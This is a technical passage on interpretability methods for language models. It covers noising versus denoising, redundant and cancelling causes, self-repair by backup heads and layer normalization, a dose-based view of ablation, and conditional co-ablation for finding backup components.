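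Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behavior, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If either of two routes is enough to produce the behavior, noising one route has no effect, but denoising it restores the behavior. If the model needs both routes, noising either one disrupts the behavior, but denoising only one does not restore it.

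Sufficiency here is relative to the corrupted run, which still contains everything the two prompts have in common. If inserting the comma neuron's activation makes the model predict as if there had been a comma, the neuron's signal can replace the missing comma's effect on the prediction. But the model may still need many other components to make that prediction.

The inserted activation also depends on earlier parts of the clean run. In the "Nobel Peace" example, noising shows that both words, the previous-token head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects what the head copied. A researcher who used only denoising might wrongly conclude that the head was unnecessary.

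Both tests can miss the same component. Suppose a later neuron needs a comma signal, which it can get by route $a$ or route $b$, and also a signal $c$ from the current token:

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\, a+b)\times c.$$

Noising $a$ has no effect because $b$ is still present. If the corrupted prompt is an unrelated sentence that lacks all three signals, denoising $a$ has no effect either, because $c$ is missing. If the corrupted prompt changes only the previous token, $c$ stays intact and denoising $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Matched prompts are therefore useful for denoising as well as noising.

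Mueller suggests giving a component a high activation where it would normally be inactive, a similar test that doesn't require pairs of prompts. For a comma neuron, this means setting its activation to about 2 after an ordinary word. If the model then predicts as it does after commas, the signal can influence the output even if removing it does nothing.

### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient to produce it. In a standard example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Ablating components one at a time leads to the same mistake when several components are each sufficient for an effect, because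 removing any one of them changes little and so each appears not to matter.

In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers hadn't. Backup components in language models resemble Billy's rock because they start to matter only after an ablation removes the component that normally performs the task. In the simultaneous case, both causes are already active in the intact model.

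Mueller warned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same effect, they often do so additively, so ablating any one of them still makes a measurable difference.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for all three ways of combining routes in GPT-2 Small. In their terms, routes combine additively in an ADDER gate, either route is enough in an OR gate, and both are necessary in an AND gate. They searched for important connections once by noising and once by denoising. They classified connections found only by denoising as OR, those found only by noising as AND, and those found by both as ADDER.

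They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the model's output distribution. Removing one connection changed little for OR gates, did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, and did much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. The OR result follows partly from the method, which counted a connection as OR only if the noising search had not selected it.

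OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, so they are plausible cases of redundancy. But this doesn't settle Mueller's question, because the components could be backups that become important only after an ablation. ADDER gates contributed significantly more to the output than the other two types, which fits Mueller's view that additive effects are common. The experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common each type is, because the proportions varied widely with the search method.

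OR gates also make automatic searches inconsistent. A search that tests connections in turn will delete whichever OR connection it tests first, because the other one is still there. The remaining connection is then necessary, so the search keeps it. Which connection survives therefore depends on the order of testing. Chen and colleagues ran the searches with 30 different random seeds and found that the circuits varied less when the searches combined noising with denoising.

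A small effect doesn't always point to redundancy. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons in Pythia-70M that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Ablating most of these neurons individually had no noticeable effect on the loss. Some may have had substitutes, but many were language detectors only briefly, early in training, and the model may never have used them.

Ablating their most important German neuron also had little effect at first. The neuron already distinguished the languages well by checkpoint 13, with an F1 score of 0.9, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. By checkpoint 100, the increase was over 10%, as the rest of the model had gradually come to depend on the neuron.

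### Effects that cancel

An ablation can also have a small effect because a component influences the output in two opposite ways. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder endangers the hiker but also causes the hiker to duck, so it makes no difference to whether the hiker lives. In a language model, a neuron might directly raise a token's logit by 1.0 while later components respond to the neuron by lowering the logit by 0.8. Ablating the neuron would then lower the logit by only 0.2, which is the correct total effect but much smaller than the direct effect of 1.0.

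Kramár and colleagues found evidence of such cancellation while studying attribution patching, a fast approximation to noising. Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. It covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas noising requires a separate run for each component.

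Cancellation makes these estimates unreliable. In the example above, if the approximation overstates the later components' response by 25%, it gives −1.0 instead of −0.8, and the estimated total effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues examined three MLP components that the method had wrongly ranked as unimportant. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. Among components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77.

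Attribution patching also fails when attention is saturated. If an attention weight is close to 1, the gradient is nearly zero, even though a larger change to the head's input could move its attention elsewhere. An ordinary ablation avoids both errors because it reruns the model with the new value. But it gives only the total effect, so a researcher who suspects cancellation has to measure the direct effect separately.

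Quirke and colleagues did this for the German neuron. On ordinary German text, removing either the neuron's direct effect or its indirect effect, which passes through later components, raised the loss, so the two did not cancel. On the selected three-token sequences, the increase came from the indirect effect.

An ablation's effects can also cancel across prompts, just as increases and decreases in loss on different tokens can leave the average loss unchanged. Averaging the absolute changes reveals these effects, but random variation between prompts also raises this average.

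### Removing all universal neurons at once

Nandan and colleagues zeroed all the universal neurons of GPT-2 Small, which were only about 5% of the total, and the model's predictions changed substantially. Zeroing all the other neurons had very little effect. The pattern held in all five copies of the model, at three points in training, and with stricter and looser thresholds for universality.

Non-universal neurons make up about 95% of the total, so the small effect of removing them is surprising and deserves an independent check. Even if the result is confirmed, it doesn't show that these neurons carry no useful information. A universal and a non-universal neuron might both signal a comma. If either were enough to produce the same output, removing all the non-universal neurons would change nothing, because the universal one would remain.

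The large effect of removing the universal neurons is just as hard to assign to individual neurons. In the two-route example, removing both routes has an effect of 1 under every rule, while removing one has an effect of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the rule. A group of hundreds or thousands of neurons could contain all three arrangements.

The result is also weak evidence about previous-token neurons in particular. When Nandan and colleagues ablated universal neurons one layer at a time, those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. That layer has many neurons that respond to the current token, whereas previous-token neurons in GPT-2 Medium are most common in layers 4 to 6. The 25 previous-token neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show are only 2% of the universal neurons they found in that model. Removing so few neurons might barely change the predictions, even if removing all universal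 neurons changes them a great deal.

Zeroing so many neurons at once could also do a lot of damage through spoofing, because later layers receive a combination of values that never occurs on real text. A more informative experiment would ablate only the previous-token neurons, replacing their values with values from prompts that have a different previous token. It would then measure the effect on tokens that follow the neurons' triggers. Ablating the same number of other neurons from the same layers would show how much of the effect is specific to previous-token neurons.

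## How later components offset an ablation

Ablating a component that carries useful information can change the output very little for either of two reasons. A parallel route may already carry the same information, so later components receive almost the same input as before. Or later components may change their outputs in a way that offsets part of the loss. Researchers call this second case self-repair, although the model has no mechanism for detecting damage. The ablation doesn't change the model's weights, and later components compute their usual functions on a different input.

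The previous section had an example of each. In one, either of two previous-token neurons was enough to keep a head's attention weight near 1. In the other, a neuron had a direct effect of 1.0 on a logit, and later components offset 0.8 of it.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by repeating the ablation with all later components frozen at their outputs from the intact model. For the pair of neurons, freezing makes little difference because the later outputs barely changed in the original ablation. In the other example, the frozen components continue to lower the logit by 0.8, so the ablation now reduces it by the full 1.0 instead of 0.2.

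### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The standard example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small performing indirect object identification, the task of naming which of two people receives something. Wang and colleagues, who first mapped the circuit for this task, found three name-mover heads that help write the right name to the output. They also found eight backup name-mover heads that do the same job when the first three are ablated.

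Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

The backups' direct contribution to the margin rose in steps as more of the three name movers were removed, from 0.57 with none removed to 1.68 with all three gone. To check that this increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.57 more than it had when only the name movers were removed, for a total loss of about 0.85. The additional loss is smaller than the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because later components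 responded to the freezing.

Both explanations for a small effect therefore apply here. The backups were partly a parallel route, because they already supplied 0.57 of the margin in the intact model. There was also self-repair, because their contribution roughly tripled after the ablation.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model at Google DeepMind. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top prediction, using replacement values from 15 other prompts to find the total effect.

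In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the prediction, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads, but noted that the name is not quite accurate because later layers compensated only partially on average.

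The late MLP layers also offset part of the loss. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the top prediction, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The output can therefore recover when a component subtracts less from the logit, as well as when one adds more.

McGrath and colleagues describe these layer-by-layer examples as "largely anecdotal". The examples also don't show whether layer 20 replaced everything layer 18 had supplied. Layer 18 might have written information that other components used, and measuring one token's logit would not show whether layer 20 wrote it too.

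### Individual heads on ordinary text

A whole attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of the Pile for the Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

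where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

A head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, in models of several sizes and families. On average, the repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount.

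Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes made up for almost none of the loss and sometimes for more than all of it, which improved the prediction. Head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M had a significant direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect was not clearly related to the change in the logit after ablation. A single figure for how much of a head's effect the model restores would hide most of this variation.

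### Rescaling by layer normalization

Some self-repair can occur without any change in later heads or neurons. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalization divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's norm. If an ablation reduces the norm, $S$ also falls, so everything left in the stream gets a larger weight.

For a head whose output reaches only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

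$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S'$ is the factor after the ablation and "logit" is the correct token's original logit. Suppose that logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% rescaling has offset more than half of the loss.

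Ablation tends to shorten the residual stream vector because components often write in similar directions. A head that strongly promotes the correct token probably writes in the same direction as other components that promote it, so removing its output shortens the vector. Replacing it with an unrelated output is unlikely to restore the length.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. No attention or MLP layer comes after a last-layer head in this model, so only the normalization can offset its loss. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

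They also compared two runs for heads in general. They froze every later component in both runs, but froze the normalization factor in only one. The comparison suggests that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

The percentage depends on the output measure because the first term is proportional to that measure. With a ratio of 1.02, rescaling adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only about 0.05 to the margin of 2.57 in the name task. When Gong and colleagues kept the original normalization factors during their ablations of GPT-2 Small, the backup heads retained about 80% of the increase in their importance. Rescaling may therefore account for a large part of self-repair on ordinary text but a small part in the name-task circuit.

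### Components that write against a signal

A later component can also offset an ablation if it normally writes against the signal that the researcher removes. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a clear case, which they called copy suppression. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If an ablation weakens the prediction, the head suppresses it less.

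Suppose earlier heads raise the logit of the right name by 3 in total, and the suppressing head subtracts a third of whatever it receives, leaving 2. If a researcher removes heads that supplied 1.5, the suppressing head still subtracts a third, but that is now only 0.5, which leaves a logit of 1. The logit has therefore fallen by 1 instead of 1.5.

Rushing and Nanda report that copy suppression partly explains the backup behavior in the name task. They also found a similar process in MLP neurons, which they call anti-erasure. Some neurons erase part of what an earlier head has written, and they erase less when that head is ablated. Only a small set of neurons was responsible on a given prompt, but the set changed from prompt to prompt, so a list of the neurons that offset a head on one prompt may be wrong for the next.

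When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in Chinchilla, the late MLP layers lowered the top prediction's logit less than before, which fits anti-erasure.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative possible explanation for self-repair. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer makes a small correction to the prediction built up so far. If an ablation makes that prediction worse, later layers have more to correct, and self-repair is a side effect. Rushing and Nanda describe their evidence for this explanation as preliminary.

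### Whether dropout is the cause

Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it might teach a model to keep backup components, and it is one of the suggested reasons for duplicate neurons in GPT-2. The Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect* showed self-repair even though DeepMind trained it without dropout or the related methods that randomly skip whole layers.

A small informal experiment on GPT-Neo, reportedly also trained without dropout, supports the same conclusion. The researcher gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and found four heads in layer 6 that attended as induction heads do. Ablating three of them lowered the loss, so they were harming the prediction, while ablating the fourth raised it. But once the fourth was ablated, ablating the other three also raised the loss, which means they were now helping the prediction.

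The researcher had the impression that compensation is weaker in models without dropout. Neither result rules this out, because neither compares two models that differ only in dropout. Dropout could still add backups or strengthen them.

### Ablation as a dose

Most experiments on self-repair compare only the intact model with the ablated one. This comparison can't show whether a later component responds gradually or starts to contribute only after a certain amount of damage. Ahmad and colleagues addressed this in an October 2026 preprint by varying how much of a signal they removed.

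They asked four models to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and they kept the 478 to 598 pairs that each model judged correctly. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping the core's activations between partners removed 53% to 57% of the total margin between the right and wrong answers.

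They then placed every possible replacement value on one scale. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and −1 replaces it with the partner's. At 0, the activation is halfway between them and no longer distinguishes the two statements.

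Zero, mean and resample ablation also correspond to doses on this scale, but the dose depends on the data. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one statement and 1 on the other, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which is past both the point where the signal is removed and the partner's value. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but it produced doses as extreme as 5.1 on pairs whose two activations were nearly equal.

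Ahmad and colleagues measured a later unit's contribution at a given dose by running the model twice with the core at that dose. In the second run, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had changed the core by the same amount in the opposite direction. The contribution $E$ is how much this replacement lowers the margin. It is positive if the unit supports the model's original verdict and negative if the unit opposes it.

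Their main claim is that the contribution follows a straight line for doses between −1 and +1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly that signal affects the unit's contribution. If $\gamma$ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit's contribution rises as the core's signal falls, and they call it a counterweight.

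Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B is a counterweight. Its own contribution is −0.393 and its slope is −0.398. In the intact model, at a dose of 1, the line gives $-0.393 - 0.398 = -0.791$, so the neuron opposes the verdict. The line gives −0.393 at a dose of 0 and about zero at −1. If an ordinary ablation happened to land at 0, the neuron's contribution would rise by about 0.40. The neuron would still oppose the verdict about half as strongly as before, though a researcher might describe the change as compensation.

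The table compares the line with the measured contributions, including doses beyond those used to fit it.

| Dose | Line | Measured on true statements | Measured on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| −1 (full swap) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| −5 | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.75 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 | 1.73 |

The line describes this neuron well up to a full swap. At −3 the measured contribution exceeds the line, and by −7 it has leveled off far below the line. Ahmad and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to the range between −1 and +1.

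They tested 81 units that could receive the core's signal, including neurons and parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 passed, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A unit passed if its slope differed reliably from zero, which doesn't show that a straight line fitted it closely. The proportion of counterweights is specific to this sample, because they had chosen units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

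The amount that one counterweight offset varied greatly between models. At a full swap, a single neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed an amount equal to 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The comparable neuron in Llama-3-8B contributed less than 2% of the remaining margin on true statements.

### The dose law in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name task, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads in the last two layers could receive the core's signal. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

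The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The slopes of the seven heads classed as backups add up to only about −0.32. In this measurement, most of the offset therefore came from the copy-suppression head suppressing the answer less, with a smaller share from the backups. This suggests that the backups are only part of the explanation, though it doesn't contradict the result of Gong and colleagues, who removed all three name movers and measured the backups' direct contributions.

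One head, the tenth in layer 11, had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues included the copy-suppression head in the core, the curve became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. The copy-suppression head had apparently been absorbing most of this head's response to the name movers. Later components can thus hide each other's reactions as well as the effect of the original ablation. This head is weaker evidence for the law than the other seven, because its response straightened only after the core was changed.

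Heads in layer 8 or earlier served as controls because they can't receive a signal from layer 9, and none of them passed the test. But when Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, one control head passed and two later heads that had passed no longer did.

### Dormant backups, standing connections or several causes

Gong and colleagues describe a backup as dormant until the removal of the primary component activates it. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the connection between the core and a counterweight is already active in the intact model, and that an ablation only releases what this connection was suppressing.

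The difference between a backup and a counterweight is smaller than it sounds, because a counterweight can also support the answer. One unit in an attention head of Mistral-7B contributes 0.302 on its own and has a slope of −0.083, so it supports the verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 without the core's signal. It can correctly be described as either a backup that contributes more after the ablation or a supporter that the core had been suppressing. The backups in the name task may be similar, since they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed.

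The views lead to different predictions about a component with a threshold. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1, receives 4 from one source, and receives −6 from the component being ablated. In the intact model its total input is −3, so it is off. With half of the component's signal removed, the input is 0 and the activation is still zero. With all of it removed, the input is 3 and the activation is about 3. The neuron was connected all along but contributed almost nothing until more than half of the signal was gone, so it is a dormant backup, and a straight line would describe its response badly.

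Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such components. Their evidence that the response is exactly linear is also limited. After fitting lines to three doses, they measured the response at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in these measurements, depending on the model, but curves with a quadratic term predicted them considerably better. The curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes. The results therefore support a gradual response that a line approximates reasonably well.

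Averaging could also hide thresholds, because each point on a line is the mean over hundreds of pairs. If a neuron switched on at a dose of 0.5 for some pairs and −0.5 for others, the average could rise smoothly even though the response on each pair was abrupt. Plotting each pair's response separately would show whether this happens.

The weights provide some independent evidence that a connection exists before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's output vector with the vectors each later unit uses to read its input. Units whose vectors aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment could not predict whether a unit was a relay or a counterweight. It predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it doesn't isolate the response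 to an ablation.

Rushing and Nanda take a third view, that self-repair is too varied to have a single clear explanation. Differences in dose may account for some of the variation they saw. If the same method gives a dose of 0 on one prompt and −3 on another, later components will respond by different amounts even if their slopes never change. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of one name mover gave doses outside −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for another. But nobody has shown that controlling the dose removes the variation on ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural partner from which to compute a dose.

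Layer normalization is harder to fit into a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues audited three counterweights, each in a different model, and found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. However, they swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. They accept that rescaling is a cause of self-repair when researchers delete a component's output, and that their audit doesn't apply to those experiments. Their law describes how individual units respond to a core signal, while rescaling affects everything in the stream at once.

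The evidence therefore best supports the view that self-repair has several causes, and that components with a fixed negative response to an earlier signal are an important one. The evidence for these components comes from one type of true/false question in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and from ten heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Evidence on previous-token neurons

None of these studies ablated a neuron identified as a previous-token neuron. Rushing and Nanda included GPT-2 Medium, but they ablated attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons, but they chose ones that distinguish true statements from false ones. It is therefore unknown how much later components offset the loss of a previous-token neuron.

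There is reason to expect a difference, because the studies mostly measured components with a large direct effect on the output, many of them in late layers. A previous-token neuron in layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium may have little direct effect, which would leave later components little to restore in the logits. Any offset might appear earlier, for example in a head that still attends to the comma. However, the 17 layers after layer 6 contain 69,632 neurons and 272 attention heads that could respond.

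The dose method would suit such a neuron well, because prompts that differ only in the previous token make natural partners. Suppose that a comma neuron's activation at "she" is 2 in "On Monday, she left" and 0 in "On Monday when she left". Setting the activation to 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 then gives doses of +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Zero ablation is the same as a full swap, and mean ablation, if the mean is 0.1, gives a dose of −0.9. As the dose falls, the contribution of a later neuron that reads the comma signal and writes against it should rise a little at each step, while that of a dormant backup should stay flat at first and then rise.

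Comparing the comma neuron's output vector with later neurons' input vectors would help choose which later neurons to measure first. However, a later neuron whose input vector isn't well aligned with that output vector could still respond if the comma signal reaches it through an attention head.

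## Testing for redundancy by removing components together

The most direct test of whether two components can replace each other is joint ablation, removing both in the same run. If either one is enough to support a behavior, the output should change little when only one is removed and a lot when both are.

### Interactions between two components

Let $E(A)$ be the drop in the output when a researcher ablates component $A$, and $E(A,B)$ the drop when the researcher ablates $A$ and $B$ together. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

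$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B).$$

In the earlier two-route example, removing both routes lowers the output by 1 under every rule. With the additive rule, removing either route alone lowers it by 0.5, so the interaction is 0. With the saturating rule, where either route is enough, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. When the output needs both routes, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

Rearranging the formula gives $E(A,B) - E(B) = E(A) + I(A,B)$, so the interaction is also how much $A$'s effect changes when $B$ is removed. A backup component should have a positive interaction with the component it backs up.

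$A$ and $B$ can also be groups. In the name-task experiments of Gong and colleagues, removing the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the groups is therefore +0.72, which is larger than the sum of their separate effects (0.58).

A negative interaction can mean either that two separate signals are both necessary or that the components form a chain. In a chain, removing a second component does less additional damage because removing the first has already broken the chain. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured 36 pairs of heads on the name task. One head in each pair came from a group that helped detect the repeated name, which included the previous-token heads. The other head used that information to steer the model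 away from the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

A positive interaction can also be misleading. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, works against the right answer, so ablating it raised the margin by 1.25. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated head 8.6 first, ablating 10.7 raised the margin by only 0.62. The interaction is +0.63 even though the heads are not substitutes, because the harm that head 10.7 does depends on head 8.6. For two components to count as redundant, removing either one should also lower performance when the other is already gone.

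Papers differ on which sign indicates redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same formula but treats a negative value as redundancy because the two components' effects overlap. But overlapping damage is different from having a spare, which hides the damage from a single ablation. Other researchers measure the gain from adding components instead of the loss from removing them, which does reverse the sign. With the saturating rule, adding either route to an empty model gains 1 and adding both also gains 1, so the interaction is −1.

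*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* also warns against dividing the interaction by the sum of the single effects. Its largest ratio, 0.678, came from an interaction of only 0.122 and a sum of 0.180. The ratio is least stable for redundant components, where it would be most useful, because their single effects are small by definition.

### Interactions among three or more components

Testing every pair can still miss redundancy. Suppose that any one of three routes is enough, so the output is $\min(1, a+b+c)$, where each variable is 1 if its route is intact and 0 if it is removed. Removing any one or two routes changes nothing, so all the single effects and pair interactions are zero, but removing all three lowers the output by 1.

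The general definition handles this case by giving every set of components its own interaction, which is whatever the smaller sets inside it leave unexplained. The joint effect of removing a set $M$ is then

$$E(M) = \sum_{\emptyset \ne T \subseteq M} I(T).$$

In the three-route example, the interaction of all three routes is 1 and every other term is zero.

Measuring all the terms requires a run for every subset, and $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, and the 25 previous-token neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show have about 34 million. Testing only pairs also requires many runs for a whole model, since the neurons in GPT-2 Medium form about 4.8 billion pairs.

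Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from GPT-2 Small's name-task circuit, including the previous-token head 4.11. By itself, this head contributed −0.02, so a researcher running an ordinary ablation study would probably have dismissed it. Its contribution ranged from −0.04 to 0.44 depending on the state of the other nine heads. Aghilar and colleagues classify almost all of this range as synergy, meaning that the head contributes more in combination with others, and very little as redundancy. A previous-token component can therefore appear unimportant because it depends on other components, even if none of them could replace it.

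### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid testing every subset by asking a narrower question: which components become more important after a particular set is gone? Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set $S$ that the researcher has chosen, such as the three name movers. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate each candidate component $u$ by itself and record the logits, $z_u$.
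3. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the logits, $z_S$.
4. With $S$ still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the logits, $z_{S,u}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 2 and 4.

The score is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S,u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change $v$ at one position,

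$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts, with $p_i$ the intact model's probability for token $i$. This is the variance of the change, weighted toward likely tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The measure doesn't require the right answer, so the method also works where the researcher has no specific task in mind.

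The subtraction matters because a component with a large effect after the removal may have had the same effect before it. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of $S$. One additional run per candidate therefore measures interactions of all orders, but only as a total in which positive and negative terms can cancel.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups look identical to irrelevant components until $S$ is gone. They imagine a model with logits

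$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right]w,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if not, $a_b$ is the activation of a backup, and $w$ is the change in the logits that either can produce. A second component has the same activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating either component changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero. No score based on a component's own activation, gradient or ablation effect can tell them apart. After the removal, $q$ is 0 and the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating the backup now removes $w$ while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

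### How well the method finds backups

On the name task, 141 heads remain after the name movers are excluded, and eight of them are documented backups. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard attribution method on the intact model, a corrected form of attribution patching, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effect before the removal, scored 0.758.

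These figures describe the whole ranking, which is less accurate at the top. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20.

The advantage over intact-model scores also has an exception. Gong and colleagues ranked heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and reached 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that consider each component separately. The result suggests starting with a similar test for neurons, checking which other neurons are active on the same tokens, because it takes little compute.

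Several controls support the view that the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the logit change. Removing these sets instead gave a ROC-AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance. When they fixed the layer normalization factors at their intact values, the ROC-AUC for removing the name movers rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because unrelated heads then appeared to grow less. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but restricting the candidates to those layers still gave 0.909.

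The starting set must contain few unrelated heads. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out some name movers did less harm, and starting with only one still gave 0.94.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether adding the top eight heads made the known circuit more complete. A circuit is incomplete if removing the same components affects it and the full model differently. They kept only the circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the resulting change in the margin with the change in the full model. The difference was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the top eight heads. Adding the documented backups instead reduced it only to 0.30, and adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

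A small gap doesn't prove that a method has found the right heads, though. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal produced an even smaller gap, 0.18, but ablating those heads changed the model's answers in ways much less similar to the changes caused by ablating the documented backups.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the four backups that behave most like name movers, using replacement values from prompts without a repeated name. Three of the four had an interaction of at most 0.02 in size with the name-mover group, so removing that group made them no more important. Several other backups did become more important, including head 10.2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and measured the whole output distribution, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Whether a head counts as a backup can apparently depend on the replacement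 value and the output measure.

### Other models, limits and cost

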